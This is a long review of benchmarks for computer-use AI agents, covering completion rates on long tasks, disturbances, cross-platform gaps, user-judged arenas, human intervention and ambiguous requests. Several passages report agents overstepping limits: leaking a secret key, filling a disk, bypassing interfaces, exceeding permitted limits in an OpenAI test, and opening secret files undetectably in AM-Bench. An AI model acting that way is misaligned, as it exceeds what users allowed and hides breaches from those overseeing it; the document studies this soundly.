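Agents that carry on regardless can also do damage that a completion rate doesn't measure. One agent uploaded a project to a code-sharing site along with a secret access key. Another noticed that the disk had about 398 MB left, downloaded 372 MB of audio files anyway and filled the disk. In 216 runs, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 bypassed the visible interface in about a third of tasks, for example by reading a website's internal data through the browser.

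The analysis compares models using one run per task, so some of the differences in their behaviour may be due to chance. Its explanations come from reading the runs, not from experiments that changed one condition at a time. For example, nobody reran the purchasing task without the late messages to see how many more agents would finish it.

### How much of the fall length could explain

Agents could complete fewer long tasks than short ones even if long tasks required no new skill. If an agent never corrects a mistake and has an independent chance *r* of getting each step right, it completes *n* steps with probability *r*ⁿ. This is the earlier calculation, and it can be fitted to real scores.

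Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, where agents take about 30 steps. This gives

*r*³⁰ = 0.835, so *r* ≈ 0.994.

For a task of 318 steps, the model predicts

*r*³¹⁸ = 0.835^(318/30) ≈ 0.15.

The predicted 15% is close to the 20.6% that Opus 4.8 completed. An error rate of one step in 170 would hardly affect a two-minute chore, but it would make most long tasks fail. So the drop from 83.5% to 20.6% doesn't prove that long work exposes a different weakness.

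But the close match is partly luck. The figure of 318 calls comes from Opus 4.7, which completed 13.9% of the tasks in those runs. Opus 4.8 made about 482 calls per task in its best run, and for that length the formula predicts a completion rate of only 5.5%. When Opus 4.8 had to make one call per step, it made about 190 calls per task and completed 18.5% of the tasks, while the formula predicts 32%. If length is measured by human working time instead, the tasks are 48 times as long and the formula predicts 0.02%.

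These results also suggest that extra calls don't always make failure more likely. Opus 4.8 completed slightly more tasks with 482 calls than with 190. Some calls check or repair earlier work, while others are a sign that the agent is struggling. In *Qwen-CUA*, the agent averaged 219 steps over all OSWorld 2.0 tasks but only 186 on those where it earned any marks, so the runs that earned none must have been longer on average.

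The formula also treats every task as average in length. If half the tasks took 100 steps and half took 536, the average would still be 318, but the predicted completion rate would be 29%, about twice the rate if every task took 318 steps. Mistakes also aren't independent. An agent that misreads the expense rules at the start may enter every later amount incorrectly, while one that notices a wrong click can click again.

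Within OSWorld 2.0, completion rates fall as tasks get longer. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed between 20% and 24% of tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. No model in the comparison completed more than 10% of tasks that take a person between 137 and 163 minutes, and none completed any of the longest tasks. Each of these groups contains few tasks, so the exact rates are uncertain.

Tasks can also be hard for reasons other than length. Of the tasks that take a person less than half an hour, 44% were hard for agents, defined as an average partial score below 30%. Some involve moving screens or checking how an edited image looks, which people handle almost without thinking.

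### Longer chains with clear goals

*OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on longer tasks with clear goals. Its 305 Linux tasks have an average of nine subgoals, which the agent has to complete in order. The tasks use 3.45 programs on average, compared with 1.34 in OSWorld, and reviewers removed tasks with vague or incomplete goals.

People labelled each step of sample runs, and the researchers used these labels to choose an AI judge, GPT-5.6 Sol. Its judgments matched the human labels on 94.1% of subgoals, almost as often as a second human reviewer's did (95.6%). GPT-5.6 Sol then graded the runs of all the agents, including its own.

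In 75.7% of tasks, Claude Opus 5 completed every subgoal except those that people had judged impossible, compared with its 83.4% on OSWorld. Opus 4.8 did best with 77.7%, but with only 305 tasks, the difference could easily be due to chance.

The compounding model fits these results well if the steps are subgoals. Suppose an agent has a 97% chance of completing each subgoal and completes no more after its first failure. On tasks with nine subgoals, it would finish 76% of tasks and complete 86% of subgoals. Opus 5 finished 75.7% of tasks and completed 85.6% of subgoals. GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't fit, since it completed 93.1% of subgoals but finished only 74.8% of tasks. It must often have missed a subgoal near the end, or missed one and carried on.

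A chain of nine clear subgoals reduces completion only moderately for the leading agents but much more for weaker ones. MiniMax M3 fell from 75.2% on OSWorld to 28.9%, often because of basic errors. Only 39% of its clicks brought it closer to the current subgoal, compared with 89% for Opus 5. The finding that agents fail for reasons other than misplaced clicks applies mainly to the strongest ones.

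Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 score almost the same on OSWorld and on OSWorld-Pro. On OSWorld 2.0, however, Opus 5 completed 44.3% of tasks in one listed run and 31.4% in the other, compared with 20.6% for Opus 4.8. Opus 5 may be better at finding unstated information and keeping track of it, which OSWorld 2.0 requires far more often than tests of short tasks or clear chains do. Changes to the tasks between June and the later runs could also account for part of the difference.

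OSWorld-Pro's judge counts a subgoal as complete if any step completed it, so an agent could enter the right figure, overwrite it later and still get credit, whereas OSWorld 2.0 checks the final state. OSWorld-Pro's runs are also shorter, averaging 76 steps for Opus 5, so the results don't show how agents would perform on clearly specified tasks that take hours.

### Pop-ups, delays and other disturbances

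Even a short task can become difficult if the screen behaves unexpectedly. In *RealGUINoise*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents the same tasks on clean screens and on screens with everyday disturbances. The 42 disturbances include pop-ups that cover a button, pages that load late, misleading search bars and incoming phone calls. The instruction and the correct result stay the same, and people confirmed that they could still complete a sample of the disturbed tasks.

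The benchmark has 172 tasks on copies of websites and 35 on Android phones. The researchers tested seven agents, five of them on the websites. Each agent attempted each task three times with a limit of ten steps, and passed if at least one attempt succeeded. The loss is relative to the clean score:

relative loss = (clean score − disturbed score) / clean score.

On the websites, every agent got worse, with relative losses from 13.8% to 42.9%. Self-Operating Computer, the best agent on clean screens, fell from 85.6% to 71.4%, a relative loss of 16.6%. WebVoyager Agent fell by about the same number of points, from 31.3% to 17.9%, but had the largest relative loss because it started much lower.

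Agents that scored higher on clean tasks did not reliably lose a smaller share of their score when disturbances were added. OpenManus lost the smallest share, 13.8%, although it scored lower than Self-Operating Computer on clean tasks. The two Android agents each completed 14 of the 35 clean tasks (40.0%). With disturbances, one completed nine (25.7%) and the other three (8.6%).

Most of the seven agents in this comparison ran on GPT-5.5, and Claude's computer-use agent ran on Opus 4.8. The results show that the harness, the software around a model, affects how well the model copes with a pop-up, but they can't show whether newer models cope better than older ones.

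Counting a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeds also tends to hide losses. Suppose an agent's chance of success on each attempt falls from 90% to 60% when the screen is disturbed. For a user who runs the task once, that is a relative loss of 33%, but the chance of at least one success in three attempts falls only from 99.9% to 93.6%, a relative loss of about 6%.

Timing disturbances did the most harm, with an average relative loss of 35.3%, followed by misleading or contradictory content (26.7%), controls that behave unexpectedly (23.1%), and changes in appearance (16.0%). The cosmetic changes to OSWorld's desktop that made Claude Sonnet 4.6 less reliable were mostly of this last, least harmful kind. A delayed page is probably harder because the agent acts on an outdated screenshot, as it did with the moving advertisement.

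The disturbances, such as pop-ups, also made agents less safe. Wu and colleagues listed unsafe actions for each task and measured the share of runs that avoided them. For Claude's computer-use agent, this share fell from 98.6% to 78.6%.

Two benchmarks from 2025 tested related changes. D-GARA interrupted agents on Android with unexpected events, and WorldGUI started desktop tasks from different states, such as with a program already open or the task half done. Newer models have replaced the ones they tested, so the scores are weak evidence of how large the problem is now.

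### Whether stronger models cope better with unfamiliar desktops

*OSWorld-Pro* allows a rough comparison between models. One group of its tasks uses less common programs, and another uses unfamiliar versions of Linux with different desktops and menus.

| Model | Less common programs | Unfamiliar Linux desktops | Relative difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.1% | 78.5% | +3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.2% | 74.7% | −8% |
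| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.6% | 68.4% | −13% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.1% | 60.8% | −26% |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash Next | 66.7% | 32.9% | −51% |
| MiniMax M3 | 40.2% | 10.1% | −75% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 20.5% | 0.0% | −100% |

Stronger models generally lost less, but Sonnet 5 had the highest score on the first group and still did much worse on the second. The two groups contain different tasks, so the last column doesn't measure the effect of the desktop alone. If the tasks on unfamiliar desktops are harder, we would expect weaker models to lose more anyway.

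Wang and colleagues suggest that the open models had little training on these desktops because there is little commercial reason to provide it. A company that uses Ubuntu may never notice the weakness, but one that uses a rare version of Linux should test an agent on that version before relying on the agent's OSWorld score.

### The same agents on six platforms

*OS-Omni* tests the same models on six platforms. Its first release, from November 2026, has 48 tasks for each platform and 12 more that involve both a desktop and an Android phone. Its builders adjusted the tasks so that people would need a similar number of steps on each platform.

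| Platform | People | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux | 74.6% | 89.6% | 85.4% | 95.8% |
| Web | 76.9% | 87.5% | 70.8% | 81.3% |
| Android | 72.6% | 77.1% | 81.3% | 66.7% |
| Windows | 78.4% | 66.7% | 62.5% | 58.3% |
| macOS | 79.8% | 50.0% | 54.2% | 39.6% |
| iOS | 75.2% | 33.3% | 41.7% | 18.8% |
| Desktop and phone together | 83.3% | 58.3% | 83.3% | 50.0% |

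People's scores varied by about 11 points, while Gemini's varied by 77. Gemini did best of all on Linux, but someone who chose it for an iPhone on that basis would have picked the weakest of the three.

Small screens and touch controls can't be the whole explanation, because two of the models did better than people on Android. Training may be part of it, because practice on macOS and iOS is more expensive. Tasks on those systems require Apple hardware, while developers can run thousands of copies of Linux or Android on ordinary servers. *OS-Omni* doesn't test this explanation.

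Windows matters most for ordinary office work, and all three models scored 12 to 20 points lower than people there. They also scored at least 22 points lower on Windows than on Linux. Epoch AI had thought that OSWorld scores might, if anything, understate what agents can do in more popular programs. These results suggest the opposite for Windows, although the Windows and Linux tasks differ and there are only 48 of each.

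The Linux results are also evidence against a simple link between the number of steps and failure. People needed an average of 67.5 steps for an *OS-Omni* task, compared with 15 for an OSWorld task. By the compounding formula, an agent that completed 90% of 15-step tasks would complete 62% of tasks 4.5 times as long. The three models completed 85% to 96% of the Linux tasks. But these tasks take people only about three and a half minutes on average, so the scores are weak evidence of how the models would do on work that takes hours.

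A high OSWorld score does not guarantee good results even on other Linux tasks. Qwen3.8-Max, which has a self-reported score of 86.1% on OSWorld-Verified, completed only three of *OS-Omni*'s 48 Linux tasks (6.3%). It completed 31.3% of the Android tasks, which is odd for a model trained on desktop tasks. A poor fit with *OS-Omni*'s harness may therefore have caused some of its failures.

Some failures by other agents would be costly outside a test. In a replica of a banking service, an agent submitted the same transfer twice. In a travel service, another agent made five confirmed bookings, but one was a duplicate and one the user wanted was missing. A user who saw only the five confirmations could easily think the job was done.

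## How agents do on users' own tasks

In most of the tests so far, the builders chose the tasks and defined success in advance. Outside a test, the user decides both. Developers can't train an agent on a request that a user invents on the spot, and the user can notice faults that a scoring script doesn't check for, such as a hotel that meets every stated condition but is on the wrong side of town. If the agent books that hotel, the user has to cancel it.

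This freedom also makes results harder to interpret. Most requests come up only once, so testers can't repeat them under the same conditions. An agent that happens to get easy requests therefore looks better than it is. Two people may also judge the same result differently. Finally, users may give an agent only tasks they expect it to complete, in which case a high success rate partly reflects their caution.

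### Users set the tasks and judge the results

*Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a website where anyone can give two agents the same request and compare them. A visitor picks Windows or Ubuntu, prepares the desktop, for example by uploading a file, and types a request. The two agents carry it out on identical virtual machines, with up to 50 steps each. The visitor then watches both recordings, says which agent did better or declares a tie, and marks each result as correct, partially correct or wrong. The site hides the agents' names until the visitor has made these judgments.

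The 1,058 participants, 821 of them paid crowd workers, cast 3,418 votes. The researchers kept 2,201 of these after removing duplicates, small talk, runs with technical faults, and any task that needed an account or a payment. This last rule excludes much of what people would want to delegate, such as answering their email or paying a bill. The participants chose the tasks and judged the results, but they worked on a borrowed computer, so they lost nothing if the agent ruined a spreadsheet.

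The users' requests averaged about 17 words. They were more ambiguous than those in OSWorld, and more of them had no single right answer. To check the judgments, three other people independently labelled 100 runs. Their agreement on correctness was 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, so people can judge these tasks fairly consistently, though less uniformly than a script.

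Users marked 8.6% of GPT-4.1's runs as correct and 52.3% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, the lowest and highest rates among the 12 agents. All 12 date from 2024 or 2025, so these rates are a poor guide to what current agents can do. The comparison with OSWorld is more useful, because it shows whether agents that did better on the benchmark also did better on users' tasks.

### Whether users rank agents as OSWorld does

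The Arena turns votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each agent a strength and predicts who will win from the difference. If one agent's rating is *d* points higher than another's, its expected chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

Claude Sonnet 4 leads Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 27 rating points, which implies that users prefer it about 54% of the time. Its 338-point lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro, the lowest-rated agent, implies a preference rate of about 87%.

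Wang and colleagues compare the order of five agents with their order on OSWorld.

| Agent | Place by users' votes | Runs users marked correct | Place on OSWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1 | 52.0% | 1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2 | 52.3% | 3 |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 3 | 49.9% | 2 |
| Operator | 4 | 37.4% | 4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 | 35.8% | 5 |

Users and OSWorld rank the five agents very similarly, agreeing on nine of the ten pairs, although the paper describes "striking ranking reversals". Only 5 of the 120 possible orders would match OSWorld's this closely. A chart in the paper puts Operator above UI-TARS-1.5, contrary to the leaderboard, and using that order lowers the agreement to eight pairs. Either way, this is modest evidence that skill on OSWorld carries over to requests people make up themselves.

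CoAct-1, which can write code as well as click, is the main exception. It had the best score on OSWorld-Verified when it came out, at about 60%, but users marked only 41.8% of its runs as correct and rated it below the first four agents in the table. With it included, the two orders match on only 10 of 15 pairs. CoAct-1 did well on technical jobs such as fixing code, but on general tasks it often used code where clicking would have worked better. This fits Epoch AI's finding that agents can complete a good part of OSWorld by writing scripts. But CoAct-1 received only 110 votes, so its rate could be off by about nine points either way. Users also judged from a recording of the screen, where work done in code is hard to see.

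The agents' ranking doesn't show how much of a benchmark gain carries over to users' own tasks, but some of their success rates give an indication. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did much better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on Online-Mind2Web, and that improvement clearly carried over to users' tasks, where its share of correct runs was 16.5 points higher, far more than chance would explain. Claude Sonnet 4 then ranked above 3.7 on OSWorld, but users marked the two correct equally often.

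Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4o sort 1,000 of the users' tasks by whether they resembled OSWorld's, and checked the sorting by hand. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came first among the agents they compared on both kinds of task, but UI-TARS-1.5 did better on the tasks that resembled OSWorld's than on the others. Specialised practice could produce this difference, although the agent may simply be better at that kind of work.

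Users' preferences between agents depended most on correctness. When both agents succeeded, users did not consistently favour the faster one or the one that took fewer steps. When both left the work incomplete, users sometimes preferred an agent that had understood the request and tried to repair its mistakes. OSWorld would score both attempts zero, even though a user may be able to finish a partly completed task in a minute.

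### A test built from real requests

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tests much newer models on everyday work, but its tasks are constructed, and no user had asked for them. To choose subjects, the team started with 10,456,576 requests that users of personal AI assistants had agreed to share for research. They grouped the requests by meaning, had GPT-6.1 Sol read a sample from each of the 250 largest groups, and kept 233 groups that made sense. The model wrote a typical scenario for each group. Developers then invented a user, a collection of files and an exact request around a scenario, and four other people reviewed each task or its setting.

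The 100 tasks include choosing an appointment, checking a bill and planning a trip. Half of the workspaces contain at least 188 files, and some include outdated notices and phishing emails. The agents use typed commands and software tools instead of clicking on a screen, so the results apply only partly to computer-use agents. They show how well the underlying models handle messy personal records, but don't show whether the models can operate an unfamiliar program.

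Koc and colleagues ran 12 models in up to five harnesses at three effort settings, with three attempts per task, for 53,100 runs. GPT-6 Astra passed the most attempts (62.5%), followed by Claude Fable 5.2 (61.9%) and GPT-6.1 Sol (61.4%). GPT-6 Astra passed at least one of three attempts on 75.1% of tasks and all three on 48.8%.

These figures mean that after one success, Astra had a 78% chance of succeeding on both other attempts. On the 50 OSWorld tasks in the earlier test of repeated runs, its chance of succeeding on four more attempts after one success was 96%. Consistency on short, tidy tasks may not extend to messier ones. But some of the inconsistency comes from the grading. GPT-6.1 Sol graded 90 of the 100 tasks, and when it graded 40 unchanged results repeatedly, it passed six of them on some tries and failed them on others.

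The marking is also strict, because an attempt must meet every criterion to pass. In one task, the agent has to pick a restaurant for a group of friends that evening. One restaurant is listed as open on a saved web page but, according to an email, is closed for a private party. Another has two branches, and the available reservation is at the more distant one. The agents chose the right restaurant in 522 of 531 attempts, but only 152 attempts passed. The request also asked the agent to name the files behind its decision, and 331 attempts failed only because the agent didn't do so.

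An answer that leaves out the file names gives a user some reason to complain, but less than one that sends them to a closed restaurant. When Koc and colleagues left out the criteria about naming sources and rejecting outdated information, Astra's pass rate rose to 74.7%. That figure is too generous, though, because using an outdated notice can ruin a plan. Astra's answers would probably satisfy the invented users at a rate somewhere between 74.7% and its pass rate on all the criteria.

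Neither rate measures the share of real everyday requests that would fail. The builders used trial runs by GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 to consider each task's difficulty before accepting it, so the failure rate depends partly on how hard they chose to make the test.

### Correct answers that break a safety requirement

The agent broke at least one safety requirement, such as keeping a private calendar entry out of a reply to a clinic, in 15.7% of all runs. Astra had the lowest rate, 9.4%. Of the 26,151 runs that met every correctness requirement, 9.9% still broke a safety requirement, which a user who checked only whether the answer was right would have missed.

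Some of these failures would be expensive. On a task about freight bills, 40.3% of attempts recommended a duplicate or incorrect payment. Others are closer to incomplete answers. In one task, 79.5% of attempts didn't ensure that someone would collect a child from school, but an agent fails this requirement even if it merely doesn't mention the pickup. The same is true of six of the ten requirements that agents broke most often in the tasks chosen for public release. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*, which summarises a TechCrunch report on the benchmark, gives the 79.5% figure but omits that it comes from a single task.

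The AI judge's errors on safety may nearly cancel out, so 15.7% is not necessarily much too high. In a sample of the judge's decisions, human reviewers confirmed only 10 of 17 safety failures and rejected 3 of 84 safety passes. Passes are far more common than failures, since agents meet 94% of individual safety requirements. If both error rates held across the benchmark, the judge would miss about 3.4 real failures and wrongly report about 2.5 in every hundred decisions. The samples are too small for a precise correction.

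The choice of harness made little difference on average but mattered for some models. Astra passed 65.3% of attempts in a harness called Pi and 55.4% in Claude Code. According to UA.News, the researchers did not test consumer products such as Muse and Claude Duet in those products' own harnesses, so customers may get better or worse results.

Another benchmark, from the University of California, Berkeley, is based on assignments that working professionals supplied from their jobs. The agents completed about one in four, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks*. This test too took place outside a workplace, so the agents had no colleagues to answer questions and correct mistakes.

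### When and why people step in

A success rate doesn't show how much work an agent leaves for its user. For *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 people using a browser agent based on GPT-4o. Each person did ten assigned tasks and ten of their own choice, for 400 runs in total. The agent showed each action before taking it, and the user could let it proceed, pause it or take over.

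People stepped in for three main reasons. They corrected the agent when it chose the wrong item or repeated an action that did nothing. They also stepped in when it went against a preference, sometimes one they hadn't mentioned. For example, people asked for toothpaste without naming a brand, and noticed the omission only when they saw what the agent was choosing. Finally, they took over when they doubted the agent could handle what came next, such as a CAPTCHA or a step that would be hard to undo.

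Users also supervised the agents in different ways. Some rarely intervened, while others often swapped control back and forth with the agent. A third group made brief corrections early and handed the task back, and a fourth took over late and finished the task themselves. A success rate would not show these differences, because a task the user finished by hand can end just as well as one the agent finished alone.

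| Tasks | Agent's steps | User's steps | Agent's time | User's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set by the researchers | 7.1 | 1.6 | 93.1 seconds | 23.9 seconds |
| Chosen by the user | 6.1 | 0.9 | 71.7 seconds | 13.8 seconds |

*Averages per task*

The user's time in the table covers only the periods when the user was in control. Users also had to watch the agent for the rest of the task, so a task of their own took about 85 seconds of their attention, not 14. When Guo and colleagues asked whether the agent had helped them finish faster, the average answer was 4.05 on a scale of 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral.

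These figures probably understate the problems, because participants could try a task up to three times and the table includes only the run they chose to submit. However, the model was from 2024, and newer agents may need less help. All participants were aged 20 to 30, and most used AI daily, so other users might supervise an agent differently.

An agent would be easier to supervise if it asked for help at the right times. Guo and colleagues trained models to predict when a user would intervene. The best one identified only 21.6% of the steps where users had intervened, and half of its warnings were false alarms. Still, after the researchers added smaller models of this kind to the browser agent, 16 people rated it higher than the original had been rated. The score for finishing faster rose to 5.25. But 12 of the 16 had never used the original agent, and the speed score reflects users' opinions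 rather than measured times.

### When delegating saves time

OpenAI says customers can delegate to GPT-6 Astra "with greater confidence", citing a test of whether models exceed their permitted limits when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, exceeded those limits in 48% of cases, and Astra in none. This is OpenAI's own result, and the test didn't measure whether the work was right or how long it takes to check, so it doesn't establish whether delegation is worthwhile.

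The time saved depends on the success rate, the cost of checking and the cost of failure. Suppose a task takes ten minutes by hand. The user gives it to an agent, does something else in the meantime and spends two minutes checking the result. If the agent has failed, the user does the whole task by hand. With a success rate of *p*, delegating takes an average of

2 + 10(1 − *p*) minutes.

If a task takes ten minutes by hand, checking the agent's work takes two, and the user redoes failed tasks by hand, delegating saves time on average at any success rate above 20%. An agent that succeeds half the time saves an average of three minutes per task, and one that succeeds 80% of the time saves six. In general, delegating saves time when the success rate is higher than the checking time divided by the time the task takes by hand.

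The threshold is low because, in the example, the check catches every failure and a failed attempt leaves nothing to fix. Suppose the user misses one failure in ten, and each missed failure, such as a payment to the wrong supplier, takes two hours to fix. The average failure then takes up 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 120 = 21 minutes of the user's time, up from 10. The agent must then succeed about 62% of the time before delegating saves time, which is roughly Astra's pass rate on ShellBench.

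If a task would take the user ten minutes and the agent also takes ten, a user who watches throughout saves no time, even if the agent is perfect. On very short tasks, checking the result can also take as long as doing the task. The median OSWorld task takes a person about two minutes, so a two-minute check would use up all the time saved, however high the agent's score.

Agents can save users more time on longer tasks. If a user could check a typical 96-minute OSWorld 2.0 workflow in 20 minutes and had to redo failed work from scratch, the agent would need to succeed about 21% of the time for the user to break even. Claude Opus 4.8, at 20.6%, would roughly meet that threshold. At the higher of Claude Opus 5's two listed rates, 44.3%, the user would save about 23 minutes per workflow on average. The saving could be larger if the user can repair failed work, or smaller if the agent has damaged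 the files.

Users also spend less time checking an agent's work when its failures are predictable. For example, an agent might complete 80% of a user's five ten-minute weekly chores. If any chore could fail, the user has to spend ten minutes checking all five and saves an average of 30 minutes a week. If the same chore always fails, the user can delegate the other four unchecked and save 40 minutes, at least until a software update changes which chores the agent can do.

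## Whether agents act on what the user means

Delegating a task saves time only if the agent does the task the user had in mind. The fifth premise was that agents do this even when the request leaves something unspecified, as requests often do. Being good at using a shop's website doesn't help an agent guess which brand of toothpaste a user wants.

### What a request can leave out

*AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of information that a request can lack: the goal, the context and the constraints. The goal is the result the user wants. The context is what the agent needs to know to produce that result, such as which file to use. The constraints are the rules about what the agent may do along the way.

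The benchmark includes requests that leave out the goal, the context, or the limits. In one task, the agent has to count the lines in a text file. The version without a goal names the file but doesn't say what to do with it. In another, the agent writes a sales report, and the version without context no longer says which of several sources is authoritative. In a third, the agent finds three times for a meeting and drafts an invitation. The version without limits no longer forbids opening private profiles.

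Information can also be ambiguous rather than missing. A request to "pick a suitable summary" of the text file states a goal, but a line count, a paragraph or a table would each meet it.

When a request leaves something unclear, an agent can guess, ask or stop. Guessing is right when one reading is much more likely than the others, or when a wrong guess is easy to undo. Asking is right when the readings lead to different results, the user is there to answer, and a mistake would be worse than the interruption. Stopping is right when the agent can't find out what it needs to know and going ahead could do lasting harm. For example, if an agent making a payment at midnight finds two suppliers with the same name and nobody is available to answer, it should leave the payment as a draft.

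Often the agent should first look for missing context on the computer, which may be in an old email or a second spreadsheet. A missing goal or limit is harder to find, because the user may not have written it down.

### Two readings of "the first textbox"

OSWorld's instructions are often ambiguous, and Epoch AI was surprised by how often working out the meaning seemed to be the hardest part of a task. One instruction is to align "the first textbox" on three slides to the right, centre and left respectively. This could mean moving the box itself or aligning the text inside it.

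On two of the slides, the text boxes also belong to groups that the program treats as single objects. "The first textbox" could then mean the top box in the group or every box in it, or the user might want the whole group moved. One of the review's two authors thought the instruction was hopelessly ambiguous. The other thought the best guess was to align the text in the top box only, which is what the grader accepts.

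An agent that makes this guess passes, but passing shows only that it interpreted the request the same way as the person who built the task. No real user had asked for these slides. If a real user had wanted the boxes moved, the same work would have been wrong, even though the agent would have had the same evidence.

Interpreting an instruction as the benchmark's builder meant it is still some evidence of understanding, because builders and users share many conventions. The two authors found that they were less likely to call an instruction hopelessly ambiguous when they were more familiar with the usual standards for slides, images or code. But an agent can also learn one group of builders' habits from practice tasks, which would raise its score without helping it understand other people any better.

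Epoch AI estimates that ambiguity affects at most 28% of OSWorld's tasks, because human testers completed 72%. This limit is too low if testers sometimes guessed right. For example, if 40% of the tasks were ambiguous and testers chose the builder's reading half the time, ambiguity would have caused failures on only 20% of the tasks. The best agents of 2026 pass about 86% of the tasks, so misreadings can explain failures on no more than the remaining 14%.

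### Clearer instructions or a better fit to the grader

In their work on repeated runs, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tested whether clearer instructions would reduce agents' failures on OSWorld. They gave GPT-5 each task's instruction, first screenshot and grader code, and had it rewrite the instruction to mention everything the grader checked. The new instruction had to sound like a person and could not give step-by-step directions.

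In the retry test, agents learned only that an attempt had failed. A second version also used the original instructions, but an AI model playing the user told the agents what was wrong.

| Model | Original instruction | Clarified instruction | Retries without explanation | Retries with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 in Agent S3 | 45.4% | 57.6% | 55.7% | 63.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.2% | 67.3% | 66.8% | 70.6% |
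| Kimi K2.5 | 35.7% | 38.2% | 49.6% | 63.4% |

*Share of OSWorld tasks completed in all three repetitions*

GPT-5 and Claude were about as dependable with one attempt at a clarified instruction as with up to six attempts at the original. Clarification gave Kimi a net gain of only nine tasks, which was not significant. Kimi gained much more from retries, and even more when it was told what it had done wrong.

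People might also misunderstand some of the requests in the study. One user wanted a note reading "APP" on a slide. Kimi added a comment, but the grader accepted only speaker notes, the text that a presenter sees below the slide. Another user wanted Times New Roman as the default font. GPT-5 changed the default for the open document, but the grader checked the default for all new documents. Both agents passed after one round of feedback.

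But the clarifications and the feedback both drew on the grader, so the results measure both how well the agents understood the request and how well they satisfied the grader. In one task, the user asks for the addresses of five self-service machines in Shenzhen, but the grader wrongly accepts only a document with exactly three entries. GPT-5's rewrite therefore asked for three addresses, and the number of successful runs rose from zero out of three to three out of three. The paper counts this as a clear improvement, although the original user would get two fewer addresses than they asked for.

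The task about a dimming screen has a similar problem. The user wanted to turn off "Dim screen when inactive", and Claude turned off the setting that controls dimming. The grader checked a different setting, which controls how long the computer waits before it treats the user as inactive. The simulated user then told Claude it had changed the wrong setting and gave the technical name of the other one. A real user would probably have been satisfied with the first attempt, and few would have known that name.

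Some rewrites also made the work easier. In a task to add the researcher Yann LeCun to a spreadsheet, the new instruction included the address of his Google Scholar profile, so the agent no longer had to search for it and risk a CAPTCHA. People corrected 25 of the 361 rewrites, 20 because the rewrite made the task impossible and five because it revealed too much. In one of the 20, the instruction was to darken a picture that the user had called too dim.

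The gains are therefore probably larger than clarity alone would bring, but most of the unreliability remains. GPT-5 originally failed at least once on 54.6% of the tasks, and clarification reduced this by 12.2 points, or about a fifth. For Claude the reduction was about a sixth. The clarified instructions included almost exactly what the grader checks, so misread instructions can't be the main reason these agents fail on OSWorld.

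In a cleaner experiment, people would write the clarifications from the original forum posts and manuals without seeing the grader. If success still rose as much, the gain would be due to clarity. Nobody has published such a test for OSWorld.

### What happens when each kind of information is missing

AM-Bench's tasks, unlike OSWorld's, were designed to separate the three kinds of gap. Huang and colleagues adapted 48 tasks from two existing benchmarks, covering work such as filtering bank transactions, sorting email and repairing a network connection. They wrote one complete version of each task and six incomplete ones, in which the goal, the context or the limits were either ambiguous or missing. Each of five models attempted every version three times in each of four harnesses, for a total of 20,160 runs.

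Graders marked completion and compliance separately. Completion means the agent produced the right result and carried out the required steps. Compliance means it stayed within the limits of the complete version, for example by not opening files that contain passwords. A run counts as a success only if it achieves both.

| Version of the request | Completion | Compliance | Success | Runs in which the agent asked |
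|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | not listed |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 13.2% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 31.8% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 11.7% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 15.6% |
| Limits ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 5.8% |
| Limits missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 4.9% |

On average, unclear goals reduced completion by 57.2 points. Unclear limits reduced completion by only 2.1 points but reduced compliance by 73.0. When the context was unclear, agents also left most tasks unfinished and used the most computing effort, with about 60% more text per run than for the complete version, probably because they spent time comparing possible sources.

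When the request left out the limits, agents completed 77.5% of the runs, slightly more than with the full request, but broke a limit in every one of them. A developer who looked only at completion would conclude that leaving out the limits made no difference.

Users can't necessarily tell from the result whether an agent overstepped its limits. In one task, DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote a report on a website's access logs in 12 runs, half with the complete request and half with a version that left the limits ambiguous. All 12 reports were identical, character for character, although the agent had opened secret material in some of the runs. OSWorld's scripts would generally miss such a breach too, because they check only the final state.

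GPT-5.6 Sol did better than GLM-5.3 when requests were complete, but worse when information was unclear or missing. With complete requests, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in about 84% of runs and GLM-5.3 in about 69%. Over the six incomplete versions, they averaged 17.0% and 23.7%, respectively. These results show that a model's success with clear requests doesn't reliably predict its success with unclear ones. They don't show that progress on clear tasks makes agents worse at unclear ones, because they compare different models rather than older and newer versions of the same model.

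These agents worked through software tools and typed commands, not graphical interfaces. Agents face much the same choice between asking and guessing in both settings, but on a screen they may see more clues, such as a warning next to a button, or may click past them. *AmbiBench* (2026) extends this kind of test to phone apps, using instructions at four levels of clarity, from detailed to ambiguous. It tests whether agents can work out what the user wants by asking during the task.

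### Whether the scoring is fair to the agents

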